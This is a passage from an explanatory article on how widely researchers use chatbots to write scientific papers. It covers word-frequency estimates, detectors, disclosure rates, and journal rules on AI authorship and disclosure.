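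The estimated minimum rate of chatbot use was about 5% for the United Kingdom and Australia and about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. It was 7% for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* combined, and 20% for *Cureus*, the journal that had run the ChatGPT contest. Kobak and colleagues cautioned that fluent writers may use chatbots just as often but delete words such as "delve". They suspected that the true rate everywhere was closer to the highest figures they found, above 30%.

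### From a minimum to an estimate

Two members of the same team later found a way to get closer to the true rate. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) analysed nearly 1.2 million papers in PubMed Central, this time including the full text. They illustrate the improvement with the word "these". They estimate that 33% of abstracts from December 2025 would have contained the word without chatbots, while 50% actually contained it. From those figures, the older method gives a minimum rate of 17%.

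But chatbots could add "these" only to the 67 in every 100 abstracts that would not otherwise have had it. Of those 67, 17 gained it, or 25%. If authors who would have written "these" anyway used chatbots as often as the others, at least 25% of all abstracts were processed with a chatbot.

The remaining gap comes from chatbot text that happens to contain none of the chosen words. A longer list narrows the gap, but almost every human abstract will also contain a word from a very long list, leaving nothing to measure. Holzwarth and colleagues tried lists of different lengths and kept the one that gave the highest minimum rate without too much statistical error. Nearly every text contained at least one word from that list, so they treated the result as an estimate of the true rate.

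| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

The older method gave figures of 12% to 16% for 2024, so most of the difference comes from the method, not from a sudden change in authors' behaviour.

The researchers tested their procedure on simulated papers in which they knew the true rate, and it was never wrong by more than two percentage points. But they supplied the human word frequencies directly, so the test checked the arithmetic but not the riskiest step, which is extending the linear trend in those frequencies from 2022 to 2025.

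The word list used to compare countries shows how much that step matters. At least one of its words appeared in 83% of full papers in 2022 and in 95% in 2025. If the human share had stayed at 83%, 12 of the remaining 17 papers in every 100 gained such a word, a rate of 71%. But if people had begun to use these words more on their own, and the human share had reached 90%, only 5 of the remaining 10 gained one, a rate of 50%.

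Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that people may pick up chatbots' vocabulary by reading it, and there is some evidence of this in speech. Other people avoid the words because they look like a chatbot's. The researchers expect both effects to be small compared with that of direct editing, and note that their estimates agree with surveys.

### Other ways to estimate the same thing

Another method starts from text that researchers know a model wrote. If a word appears in 2% of sentences by people, 12% of sentences by a model and 4% of sentences in new papers, then a model having written one in five of the new sentences would explain the 4%. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to the frequencies of many words in 1,121,912 papers and preprints up to September 2024. For that month, the estimated share of model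 sentences was 23% in computer science abstracts on arXiv and 9% in abstracts in the Nature group's journals.

The weakness of this method is its sample of model text, because researchers have to guess which models authors use and what they ask for. According to Holzwarth and colleagues, two teams that used the method on computer science abstracts from early 2024 arrived at estimates of 18% and 35%.

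In *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, Saad and Ting (2026) learned what assisted writing looks like from the 392 astronomy papers whose authors disclosed using a model, rather than from artificial text. Their automated search had to distinguish these disclosures from mentions of the Gemini telescopes and of colleagues named Claude. The disclosing papers used typical chatbot words 2.6 to 6.8 times as often as papers written before 2020. Saad and Ting then counted such words in 207,111 papers, adjusting for each paper's length.

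Researchers estimated that 54% of astronomy papers from 2025 showed traces of language model use. This was the lowest of three estimates, each based on a different assumption about how human vocabulary would have changed since 2020 without language models. The highest was about 80%. When the researchers varied other assumptions as well, the estimate stayed at or above 36%. The range is wide for such a large sample, but it reflects the uncertainty better than the small margins of error calculated from the number of papers alone.

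Chatbot traces are also fading. In astronomy, the surplus of words typical of chatbots in assisted papers more than halved between 2023 and 2026. Authors have learned to remove the best-known ones, and newer models may use them less. A method that assumes a fixed word list and a fixed surplus could mistake this for a fall in chatbot use.

### How much of a paper a trace represents

An estimated 89% of papers show traces of a chatbot, but the share of text that chatbots wrote may be much smaller, because one edited paragraph is enough for a paper to count and the typical full paper in the biomedical sample has about 5,200 words. Holzwarth and colleagues took random passages of 255 words, about the length of an abstract, and found traces in 68% of those from discussion sections in December 2025 but in only 32% of those from methods sections. Authors seem to want more help with making arguments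 than with describing what they did.

These methods also do not show what the chatbot did. He and Bu, whose study of journal policies appears below, told The Scientist that their method could not reliably distinguish text a model had polished from text it had written outright. Both uses can leave the same words in a paper, but many journals treat them differently.

Some uses of ChatGPT don't show in a paper's wording. *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge* (2026) measures how closely each paper resembles model text, but its authors concede that they cannot rule out missing heavily revised text or uses other than writing. For example, an author may ask a chatbot for references, as happened in many cases of fabricated ones, and paste them into text that shows no sign of a model. The measure also gave some papers from before 2023 a score above zero, partly because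 academic prose was already standardised, so the study relies on the jump after 2022 rather than the score itself.

### Judging a single text

All these estimates describe large collections of papers. An editor with one manuscript needs to know about that manuscript, which is a harder problem.

In the best-known early test of human readers, Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write abstracts for real medical papers and mixed them with the originals. Reviewers who were not told the source of each abstract recognised 68% of the generated ones, but also mistook 14% of the real ones for generated text.

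Those rates are less useful to an editor when few abstracts are generated. If 10 of 100 abstracts were generated, reviewers with the same accuracy would catch about 7 and wrongly flag about 13 genuine ones, so roughly two in three accusations would be false. If half were generated, they would catch 34 and wrongly flag 7. The reviewers also knew that some of the abstracts were fake, unlike ordinary reviewers, and the fake abstracts came from an early chatbot and had no human editing.

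Early detectors, the programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a text, had a worse fault in that they often mistook the writing of non-native English speakers for a machine's. In 2023, a team led by Weixin Liang, who also led the study of 1.1 million papers, gave seven detectors 91 English essays that non-native speakers had written for a language test. On average, the detectors classed 61% of these essays as machine-written, but they made few mistakes with essays by American schoolchildren. The detectors mostly measured how predictable the wording was, and people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably. Salvagno and colleagues had feared this kind of error, which affects the authors who have the best reason to ask a chatbot for help with their English.

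Detectors have improved a great deal since then. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter of a research organisation that tracks AI, describes a test of three leading detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. They rarely flagged human text and missed at most 0.7% of the passages that models wrote from basic prompts. When Epoch AI gave the models five samples of an author's work and asked them to imitate it, the detectors missed on average 38 of 297 passages, or about 13%. They missed about 26% when the author was a scientist.

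An author can therefore hide a chatbot's part in a paper about a quarter of the time using a few samples of earlier work. The test also compared wholly human text with wholly generated text, but a typical paper is a human draft that a chatbot has partly reworded. The rate of false alarms can also be low on average but higher among second-language authors, so a journal should see their rate separately.

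The company unslop (2026) ran the detector it sells on 12,750 arXiv papers. It set the threshold so that the detector flagged only 0.4% of papers from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT. At that setting, the detector flagged about a third of new papers. The company benefits from a high figure, but the old papers are a good control, because a detector that mistook human writing for AI writing would flag them too.

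Abstracts are a poor guide to AI use in the rest of a paper. According to the company, the detector can score the same paper below 20% on its abstract and above 70% on its main text. The detector identifies only about 85% of AI-generated academic text, so the real share may be higher than a third.

Even with a 0.4% error rate, a publisher that received 25,000 manuscripts, half of them written without AI, would wrongly flag about 50. A flag is therefore a reason to ask the author about AI use, but it cannot show misconduct, because the journal may permit that use.

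### What authors tell journals

The JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, has required authors to answer questions about AI use since 2023. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* that authors disclosed AI use in about 3.3% of manuscripts submitted to 13 of its journals. The most common purpose was correcting or refining the language, at 68%.

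BMJ Group, a British publisher, introduced a similar requirement in April 2024. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) examined 25,114 research manuscripts submitted to 49 BMJ journals between April and November 2024. Authors disclosed AI use in 5.7% of them and most often named chatbots, especially ChatGPT. AlFayyad and colleagues compare this with surveys in which 28% to 76% of researchers said they used AI.

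The disclosure rate at JAMA rose during the study. Perlis and colleagues put it at up to 6%, close to the BMJ figure, in *Author AI Disclosure*, a published reply to a reader. They suggest that authors disagree about which uses to disclose. An author who regards a chatbot as a better spelling checker may in good faith report no AI use. Peer reviewers disclosed AI use even less often than authors. JAMA advises reviewers not to enter confidential manuscripts into AI models, so a reviewer who disclosed doing so would be admitting they had ignored this advice.

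Disclosures in published papers are much rarer. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 of them, or 0.1%, disclosed AI use. According to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI*, the rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. That is still less than a tenth of the rate at which BMJ's authors disclosed AI use in 2024.

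This is probably due in part to how authors were asked. BMJ required authors to answer a question before they could submit, whereas a statement appears in a paper only if the author remembers to write it and the journal prints it. An answer on a submission form may never appear in the article.

Times Higher Education also reports that only one in 40 papers that He and Bu suspected of AI use disclosed it. If that ratio covers all 75,000 papers, they suspected about 3,000, or 4%, which is low compared with other estimates. If it covers only the first quarter of 2025, when 0.43% of papers disclosed AI use, they suspected about 17%. A detection method that misses AI use overstates how often authors disclose it.

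Disclosure is rarer in astronomy. Saad and Ting found disclosures in 0.81% of papers from 2025, and about one disclosure for every 66 papers with signs of language model use. They examined 150 other papers for disclosures their search had missed and found none. Almost all the disclosures gave the purpose as grammar, clarity or language editing. The astronomy blogger telescoper, who edits the *Open Journal of Astrophysics*, writes in *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (2026) that in their experience even authors who disclose AI use understate it.

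Papers that disclose chatbot use are a useful record of how people use these tools, but there are few of them. Library Learning Space presents a study by the information scientist Kayvan Kousha of 1,759 papers, up to August 2024, whose acknowledgements mention ChatGPT. Kobak and colleagues' minimum estimate implies more than 100 times as many assisted papers in biomedicine alone in 2024.

### Do journal policies make a difference?

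He and Bu also compared 5,114 journals, using more than 5.2 million papers. By then 70% of the journals had adopted policies on AI, most of which required disclosure. Use of AI writing tools grew strongly in journals with and without policies, with no significant difference between the two groups. Growth was fastest in countries where English is not the main language, in the physical sciences and in journals that publish many open-access papers.

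He and Bu conclude that the policies have largely failed to promote transparency or restrain AI use. The tiny number of disclosures supports the conclusion about transparency well. The failure to restrain use is less serious than it sounds, because a policy that permits language help and asks authors to mention it is not meant to reduce use. One would expect the equal growth in both groups if authors used the permitted help without disclosing it.

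The comparison also cannot show what would have happened to the same journals without a policy. Journals that adopted one may already have had the most AI-assisted submissions.

### What researchers say in surveys

Researchers can admit to more in a survey than they would to an editor who will decide on their paper. Holzwarth and colleagues collected surveys that asked about uses likely to change the text of a paper. The table shows some of these surveys.

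| When | Who answered | Use of a language model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2023 | 3,838 postdoctoral researchers | Refining text | 20% |
| November 2023–April 2024 | 816 researchers | Fixing grammar or rephrasing | 50% |
| | | Drafting paragraphs from ideas | 21% |
| March–May 2024 | 5,229 researchers | Editing their own paper | 28% |
| | | Writing a first draft | 8% |
| April–June 2024 | 226 medical researchers | Writing | 8% |
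| July–August 2025 | 341–557 people in academia, health care and other fields | Writing assistance, including copyediting and translation | Over 70% |

Use has clearly grown, but estimates depend as much on the wording of the question as on the date. In the spring of 2024, 8% of researchers reported use for drafting, and 28% of the same group reported use for editing. The drafting figures are more useful for estimating how many papers contain text composed by a chatbot, and the editing figures for estimating how many authors had something to disclose under a strict rule.

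Sources can report different results from the same survey. In 2023, *Nature* asked over 1,600 scientists whether they used AI to help write manuscripts. Sakhnovsky, in *Can JAMA Network Authors Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Content?*, reports that nearly 30% did, while Holzwarth and colleagues report 21%. The two may have calculated their percentages from different groups of respondents.

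Surveys can err in both directions. People who are interested in AI are more likely to answer a questionnaire about it, which raises the figures, while some users won't admit to using it even anonymously, which lowers them. Surveys also count people, while the other methods count papers. Someone who used a chatbot once last year is a user in a survey even if none of their published papers shows a trace of it. Co-authorship has the opposite effect, since one user among six authors is enough to leave traces in a paper.

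The surveys and the newest word counts roughly agree, which is encouraging. More than 70% of survey respondents in mid-2025 said they used a model for writing, and Holzwarth and colleagues found traces of model use in 77% of that year's full papers.

### What disclosing costs an author

He and Bu suggest that authors stay silent because they fear the stigma of admitting AI use. Experiments outside science show that the fear has some basis. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, ran thirteen experiments on trust in people such as professors, analysts and managers who used AI in their work. Participants consistently had less trust in those who disclosed it than in those who said nothing, whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Participants who viewed technology favourably reacted less strongly but still trusted the disclosers less.

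The experiments did not involve journal editors or readers judging a research paper. Scientists who use chatbots themselves may be more forgiving of a disclosure that AI was used for language editing, or harsher because they know what chatbots get wrong. The results do show that honesty about using AI can count against a person, and an author who expects this has little reason to disclose AI use.

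Authors who disclose chatbot use lose readers' trust partly because readers misjudge the papers without a disclosure. Suppose 50 of 100 papers had help from a chatbot and 5 of those disclose it. Of the 95 papers without a disclosure, 45 also had help, which is 47%. Readers who trust these papers much more are treating the lack of a disclosure as evidence that the author worked alone, when it is barely evidence at all. If a journal's readers knew this, the five authors who disclosed would lose less trust by comparison.

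Detection tools do little to reduce the incentive to hide ChatGPT use. An author who discloses it may lose trust, while one who does not risks only being flagged by a detector, which is not proof on its own. Publishers have retracted papers over fabricated references, but those authors were caught because anyone can look up a reference. Readers have no comparable way to check whether ChatGPT wrote a polished paragraph.

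### Mathematics in 2026

In mathematics, disclosure of AI use has become common within months. Epoch AI counted the arXiv mathematics preprints that acknowledged AI use and found that their share rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August (Abrishami, 2026, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). In 6% of the August preprints, the authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. By late November, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions.

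For a hand count made between those two dates, De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, opened all 152 new submissions in two areas of mathematics from one week in September.

| Statement in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 55.9% |
| No AI used | 6 | 3.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| AI used for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |

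About 40% of the papers therefore disclosed some use. De Bie believes that even the figure for mathematical use is probably too low.

The higher rate in mathematics suggests a different culture of disclosure from medical journals, where the rate was 3.3% to 5.7%, but timing explains some of the gap. The BMJ manuscripts are from 2024 and the mathematics papers are from 2026. Disclosure has also grown in astronomy. Among the papers that Saad and Ting analysed, 153 from 2025 disclosed AI use, as did 175 from the first half of 2026 alone. If the number of papers stayed steady, the 2026 rate is about 2%, still far below mathematics.

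The main difference is what authors disclose. In mathematics, AI now finds arguments and proves results, so not disclosing it would misrepresent who did the work. Mathematicians also risk less by disclosing it, because readers can check a proof whatever its origin but can't check the judgement behind a clinical paper's discussion in the same way. Only 8 of De Bie's 152 papers (5.3%) disclosed using AI only for language, typesetting or figures. That is almost the same as the total disclosure rate at BMJ's journals, which suggests that mathematicians are little more willing than doctors to disclose that AI corrected their prose.

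The statements also vary in how much they reveal. De Bie points out that in mathematics "proofreading" can mean checking the spelling or checking the proof. Some authors refuse to name the model they used. Kretschmer (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas, gives a fuller statement in *On AI Disclosures*, naming the model, listing its tasks, including finding examples, recalling forgotten words and helping with the bibliography, and stating that a human wrote all the text.

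De Bie also sent individual letters about all 152 papers, politely asking authors who had not included a statement to add one, even if they had used no AI. By the time of writing, 33 had replied, and several promised to include a statement in their next revision. De Bie had planned to continue for a second week but stopped after the first because the letters took too much time.

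## Rules on authorship, disclosure and permitted uses

Journals wrote their first rules on chatbots quickly. In January 2023, after several papers had listed ChatGPT as an author, *Nature* and *Science* announced policies within days of each other, but their policies differed on whether authors could use text written by a chatbot.

### The first rules, 2023

Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, banned text from ChatGPT and all other AI tools on 26 January. He reasoned that authors certify their work as original, whereas text from ChatGPT is "plagiarized from ChatGPT" (Becker's Hospital Review, *ChatGPT can’t be an author, scientific journal editors and publishers say*). According to *Science (AAAS) AI Policy*, a guide from Manusights, which checks manuscripts before submission, Thorp treated a breach as scientific misconduct equivalent to altering images.

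*Nature* and the other Springer Nature journals adopted two rules on language models, according to *Springer-Nature Sets Policy on Using ChatGPT* (2023), a notice from NISO, an American standards body for publishers and libraries. No language model may be an author, because an author is accountable for the work and a program cannot be. Researchers who use a language model must document its use in the methods or acknowledgements, or elsewhere if the paper has neither section.

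Thorp's argument is hard to reconcile with Thorp's own view that ChatGPT is not an author. Plagiarism means passing off another author's work as one's own, and a program that cannot be an author has no work to steal. The remaining fault is that the paper misleads readers about who wrote it, which disclosure corrects. Ordinary plagiarism is still possible, because a model can reproduce a person's sentences or ideas without credit. Disclosure does not prevent this, but a ban would if authors obeyed it.

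The main editors' organisations all ruled out chatbots as authors and expected authors to disclose their use. The World Association of Medical Editors (WAME) issued its recommendations in January, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, in February, and ICMJE in May. COPE added that a program is not a legal entity, so it cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement.

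*JAMA*'s editors took a position between those of *Nature* and *Science*. In an editorial at the end of January 2023, they discouraged authors from submitting AI-created text, but allowed it if the authors described it and named the tool. A later version of the rule, in the American Medical Association's *AI in Scholarly Publishing*, dropped this discouragement and asked authors to report the tool, its version and maker, the dates of use and the content it helped to produce. It exempted basic tools for checking grammar, spelling and references.

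Purdy compared publishers' policies in *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements* and found that only the *Science* journals forbade AI text. They dropped the ban on 16 November 2023, according to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023). Authors could now use AI in writing if they noted it in the cover letter and the acknowledgements and disclosed the tool, its version and the full prompt. Thorp and a fellow editor explained that they had started with strict rules while they watched how scientists responded, and cited the changes at ICMJE, WAME and the Council of Science Editors.

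### What journals require in 2026

In January 2026, ICMJE (2026) added a separate section on AI, Section V, to the recommendations that many medical journals follow. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* states that nobody may list or cite AI as an author, and that humans are responsible for the accuracy of whatever it helps to produce. Authors, reviewers and editors who use AI should disclose the tool and its purpose. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* adds that authors should describe the use in both the cover letter and the manuscript, and may not cite AI output as a primary source. ICMJE warns that journals may treat nondisclosure as misconduct in some circumstances.

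Section V contains no exemption for small uses. Taken literally, it covers an author who had a chatbot correct one comma. Several large publishers have therefore set their own thresholds, which differ.

The JAMA Network's August 2026 guidance is among the most detailed. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) quotes its central principle, that authors are responsible for all content, regardless of who or what produced it. *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), from the rheumatology news site RheumNow, sets out the individual rules. Its author discloses using AI to research and organise the article, so anyone planning to submit should check the journal's own table.

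According to RheumNow, authors may not use AI to generate or format references. Editors had received a growing number of manuscripts with plausible citations, some naming real authors, to papers that did not exist. Authors also may not use AI to draft opinion pieces, letters to the editor or online comments, because editors had seen a surge of such pieces, often from people without expertise in the topic. Nor may they use AI to help write replies to reviewers. For research articles, authors may use AI to prepare the manuscript, search the literature and translate if they disclose it. They need not disclose grammar and spelling checks.

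*Updated generative AI policies for journals* (Zhang, 2026) describes the rules that the publisher Elsevier revised in the same month. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, sets stricter rules for its journals in *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies*. In the table, "disclose" means authors may use AI for the task if they disclose it.

| Use of AI | JAMA Network | *Science* journals | Elsevier | Royal Society |
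|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting grammar and spelling | No disclosure | No disclosure | No disclosure | Disclose |
| Rewording for clarity | Disclose | No disclosure | Disclose if the changes are substantive | Disclose |
| Drafting text | Disclose; forbidden in opinion pieces, letters and comments | Disclose | Disclose | Forbidden |
| Help with references | Forbidden to generate or format them | No disclosure for help in gathering them | Author must check them | Author must check them |

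The rules conflict most over references. The evidence supports JAMA's rule on formatting, the step that apparently introduced the false references in the retracted PNAS commentary. JAMA still allows AI literature searches. An author can follow both rules by letting a chatbot suggest papers but taking the reference details from a database or reference manager. Neither rule covers unsupported citations.

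Authors are responsible for false references whether or not a chatbot suggested them, so the exemption at *Science* has a rationale. But editors rarely check reference lists, and disclosure would at least tell them which lists to check first. The exemption is also odd because editors can confirm a false reference more quickly than the errors left by most other uses of AI.

Some publishers base their disclosure rules on the type of tool instead of how it is used. *Use of artificial intelligence tools in the publishing process*, a comparison of publishers' guidelines, reports that Sage requires disclosure for "generative" tools such as ChatGPT but not for "assistive" ones such as Grammarly. This distinction is simple to apply but outdated, because both products can now correct punctuation and write whole paragraphs. Rules based on use are harder to enforce but reflect what readers care about.

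### Why a chatbot cannot be an author

Manusights checked 49 journal and publisher policies, and none allows AI as an author. Under ICMJE's definition, an author must contribute substantially to the work, draft or critically revise the text, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for it. A chatbot can plausibly do the first two, so the argument against AI authorship depends on approval and accountability.

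In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) give the fullest version of the argument. They distinguish causing something from being morally responsible for it. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a shop caused the damage but is not to blame, because the child cannot act on moral principles. The parent, who had a duty to supervise, may be to blame. They argue that a moral agent must understand its duties and be internally motivated to fulfil them, and that there is too little evidence that current AI systems meet either condition. For the same reason, they argue, an AI system cannot validly consent to publication.

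Philosophers dispute this account of moral agency, and Resnik and colleagues acknowledge that some set a lower standard. The practical argument against chatbot authorship does not depend on it. If readers find that a trial's data are impossible, the journal needs someone who can produce the records, correct the paper and face consequences if the fault was reckless. A chatbot has no job or reputation to lose, and the version that wrote the paper may have been withdrawn by the time anyone asks.

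The most difficult objection concerns papers to which no person contributed enough to qualify as an author. Suppose an AI agent designs a study, analyses the data and writes the paper, and a scientist reads it and suggests minor changes. Under ICMJE's definition, neither the scientist nor the agent is an author. Resnik and colleagues reply that people should contribute more from the beginning. Failing that, a person could audit the data or reproduce an experiment afterwards, though they call this less than ideal. Their reply is useful advice for scientists planning a project, but it does not help an editor who receives a finished and useful paper. It may also tempt people to add a token task to qualify as authors.

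Resnik and colleagues also consider the argument that journals should stop asking who wrote a text, since nobody can reliably tell. They answer that editors could never reliably detect ghostwriting either, and it was still wrong. Chatbots have made the deception easier, though. Earp, Schüklenk and colleagues (2026), in *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship*, point out that anyone who wanted to sign somebody else's paper used to need the real writer's collusion or had to risk a complaint, neither of which is true of a paper written by a language model.

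### Papers signed by a model or a company

In mathematics, two AI companies have departed from the rule that only people sign papers. Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026 that Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author, while OpenAI signs papers as a company. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans.

Listing the model as the author is candid about who did the work. If Claude found the argument, a human byline would credit the wrong party, which authorship rules exist to prevent. But the model cannot answer for the paper. Naming a company as the author partly solves this, because a company can issue corrections, employ people to answer questions and be sued. Readers still cannot tell which individuals checked the work, however, and the credit goes to a firm that gains commercially from the result.

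Resnik and colleagues would accept neither. They note that American law has treated corporations as legal persons for over 130 years but still does not recognise them as inventors. They argue that legal status would not make AI an author in any case. They suggest giving each AI research agent a tracking number, like a serial number on a microscope, which would record its contribution without calling it an author and let others trace its errors across papers.

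The dispute matters less for medicine than it may seem. Mathematicians argue mainly about credit because readers can check a proof. Readers of a clinical trial cannot see the patients' records and have to trust whoever did. Medical journals therefore have a stronger reason to insist on a human author, and that reason would remain even if mathematicians agreed that machines deserve credit.

### Forbidding AI text in some genres

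Editors who agree that only people can be authors still disagree about how much a chatbot may help authors. There is a good case for JAMA's ban on AI drafting in opinion pieces and letters. A research article reports data that exist apart from its wording, so a chatbot can phrase the report without changing what the study found. An opinion piece has no such data, and its value lies in an experienced person's judgement. Letters are short and count as publications, so a chatbot lets one person send dozens to journals in fields they do not know. The work of writing each letter used to limit how many editors received, and that limit is lost if software does the writing.

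The main objection to the ban is that editors cannot enforce it against the people it targets, because detectors are too unreliable to settle any individual case. Honest authors will obey it, and even with grammar checks exempt, a doctor with a sound opinion and weak English loses more by obeying than a fluent one does. Editors can also judge a letter by its argument, and a journal worried about volume could limit how many letters each person may submit.

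The ban is therefore easiest to justify where the text is supposed to show what a particular person thinks, and harder to justify as a way to control volume. The Royal Society's rule goes much further, limiting AI in the writing of any paper to improving readability and language. That would rule out using AI to write a first draft of a methods section from the author's own notes, even though the author could check every sentence.

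### Allowing AI and requiring disclosure

ICMJE and Elsevier let authors use AI in most writing if they disclose it. Resnik and colleagues give four reasons for disclosure: it assigns credit fairly, helps others evaluate and reproduce the research, leaves a record for any later investigation, and promotes trust. The second reason is the most concrete, because a reviewer who knows that a chatbot drafted the discussion has a reason to check whether the cited papers support it.

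Goldberg, Freeman and colleagues (2026), who edit a psychiatry journal, call disclosure of AI use important but insufficient in *On the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Publishing*, because it does not resolve the larger concerns about scholarship, ownership of ideas and scientific integrity. They compare some uses of AI to help from a librarian, an editor or a careful research assistant, and see particular value in translation for authors who write in a second language.

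Disclosure also fails if authors stay silent, as most do. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, describes a double bind in which authors may fear that reviewers will mark down a polished manuscript that discloses AI use, but also that the journal will question awkward English written without AI.

Interviews with editors suggest that authors have some reason to worry about disclosing AI use. In *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure*, Lingard, Driessen and Oswald (2025) spoke to 18 editors, 14 of them at journals on the education of health professionals. Nearly all wanted authors to name the tool and the task and to include a statement of responsibility. All described their journals as non-punitive, but one said that colleagues had singled out papers for discussion because the authors had used AI, even though the submission form promised that disclosure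 would not affect the decision. Nearly half did not know how their submission system asked about AI use. The sample is small and mostly from one field, so the interviews show that such treatment happens but not how often.

One remedy is to require a statement from everybody, including authors who used no AI. An author who used AI could then hide it only by lying. The American Astronomical Society's *New Guidelines on AI Use in AAS Journals* announced such a requirement for all new submissions from late 2026, with sample wording. Two of the four researchers behind the paper by Earp and colleagues had earlier defended the same idea as a way to make disclosure normal. The requirement may have limited effect, though, because few authors disclosed AI use to BMJ journals even when asked at submission.

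Stefanacci, in *A Costly Misdiagnosis*, would stop asking authors whether they used AI and ask only whether they can defend everything they have signed. This removes the stigma of admitting AI use and loses little where authors check their work. However, such accountability takes effect only once somebody finds an error, and many false references have gone unnoticed in print. Stefanacci's own article describes how AI tools contributed to it, so Stefanacci evidently saw some use in telling readers, despite opposing compulsory disclosure.

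### How much detail to disclose

Journals that require disclosure also have to decide how much detail to ask for. Several scholars, including Kendall, want authors to submit every prompt and answer that influenced the manuscript, even if they used ChatGPT only for style. Kendall gives the example of an academic with numerous papers on seemingly unrelated subjects, each with a note that ChatGPT "partially generated" it. The note satisfies current rules, but readers cannot tell from it whether ChatGPT wrote 1% of a paper or all of it.

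Earp and colleagues acknowledge that full chat logs could expose undeserved authorship and help others spot people's ideas that a model reproduced without credit. They still oppose requiring logs for ordinary writing help. Dishonest authors can leave out incriminating prompts. An honest author who used three models over several months has to assemble hundreds of pages that no unpaid reviewer will read. Authors who expect strangers to read their prompts may also stop trying out half-formed ideas. Journals also do not ask for emails in which a colleague suggested better wording.

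They would instead require a short declaration in every paper, and prompts only where these affect the validity of the research, such as when a model analysed the data. The *Science* journals have moved in this direction. They required the full prompt in November 2023, but according to Manusights they now ask for the model's name and version. The Royal Society's journals keep the right to request prompts and outputs, and may reject authors who cannot supply them. This places no burden on most authors, but careful ones should keep a record of both.

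### Disclosing only substantial use

Resnik and Hosseini (2025) would make disclosure mandatory only when the use of AI is both intentional and substantial. Use is intentional if the author uses AI directly for a specific purpose, which excludes the AI built into a search engine. It is substantial if AI makes decisions that affect the results, or generates or analyses content, data or images. Authors would therefore have to disclose using a chatbot to draft a paragraph or classify scans, but not to correct spelling.

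In *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, Hosseini et al. (2025) abandon their earlier view that authors should always disclose AI writing assistance, and call mandatory disclosure unnecessary and counterproductive. According to Earp and colleagues, two of Hosseini's reasons are that authors often cannot say which parts of a text came from AI, and that disclosure may expose people who write in a second language to prejudice. A disclosure threshold also makes the remaining disclosures more informative, because readers do not have to find the one that matters among hundreds about punctuation.

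The weakness of these rules is the unclear boundary between superficial and substantive use, which one editor interviewed by Lingard and colleagues called "a very gray line". Matsubara notes that many journals require disclosure for "revising" or "editing" but not for "checking grammar", although the same request can lead to either. Authors decide for themselves which side a use falls on, and fear of the consequences pushes them towards not disclosing it. Polishing can also change the scientific content. In August and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's language edits removed key information, so a use that the author considers minor may matter a great deal to a reader.

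*Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* proposes a compromise in which authors would tell editors about every use of AI but tell readers only about uses that could influence the science. Editors could then ask about doubtful cases, and readers would not see notices about help with grammar. This keeps stigma out of the printed paper but does not protect authors from stigma among the editors who decide whether to publish.

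### Encouraging authors to use AI

*NEJM AI*, a journal about AI in medicine from the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, supported and encouraged authors' use of language models in an editorial in its first issue. Good evidence supports this position, since GPT-4o made abstracts of surgical trials more complete, and authors who cannot pay an editor have the most to gain. Encouragement also counters the stigma of using these models, because authors have little to fear from disclosing a practice that the journal recommends.

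Authors with weak English are the least able to notice a harmful edit. A general call to use AI tools also reaches people who will not check the output, and it may bring editors more manuscripts that are polished but careless. *NEJM AI*'s current policy is more cautious than the position in its first issue. According to Manusights, the policy uses ICMJE's wording, asks for disclosure and does not encourage use.

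Journals can avoid much of the problem by encouraging uses whose output authors can check against their own work, such as having a chatbot compare an abstract with the reporting checklist or suggest language corrections one by one. This reasoning does not apply to references or to drafting from scratch.

### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what disclosure is for. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026) describes a discussion about whether it should serve accountability, reproducibility, ethical transparency or all of these. If the aim is reproducibility, authors need to report their prompts, at least for data analysis. Reporting prompts used for wording makes little sense because, as an editor in Lingard and colleagues' study objected, the same prompt can produce different text the next time. If the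 aim is accountability, the author's signature may be enough. If it is fair credit, authors need to disclose ideas and passages that came from AI, but hardly need to mention corrected spelling.

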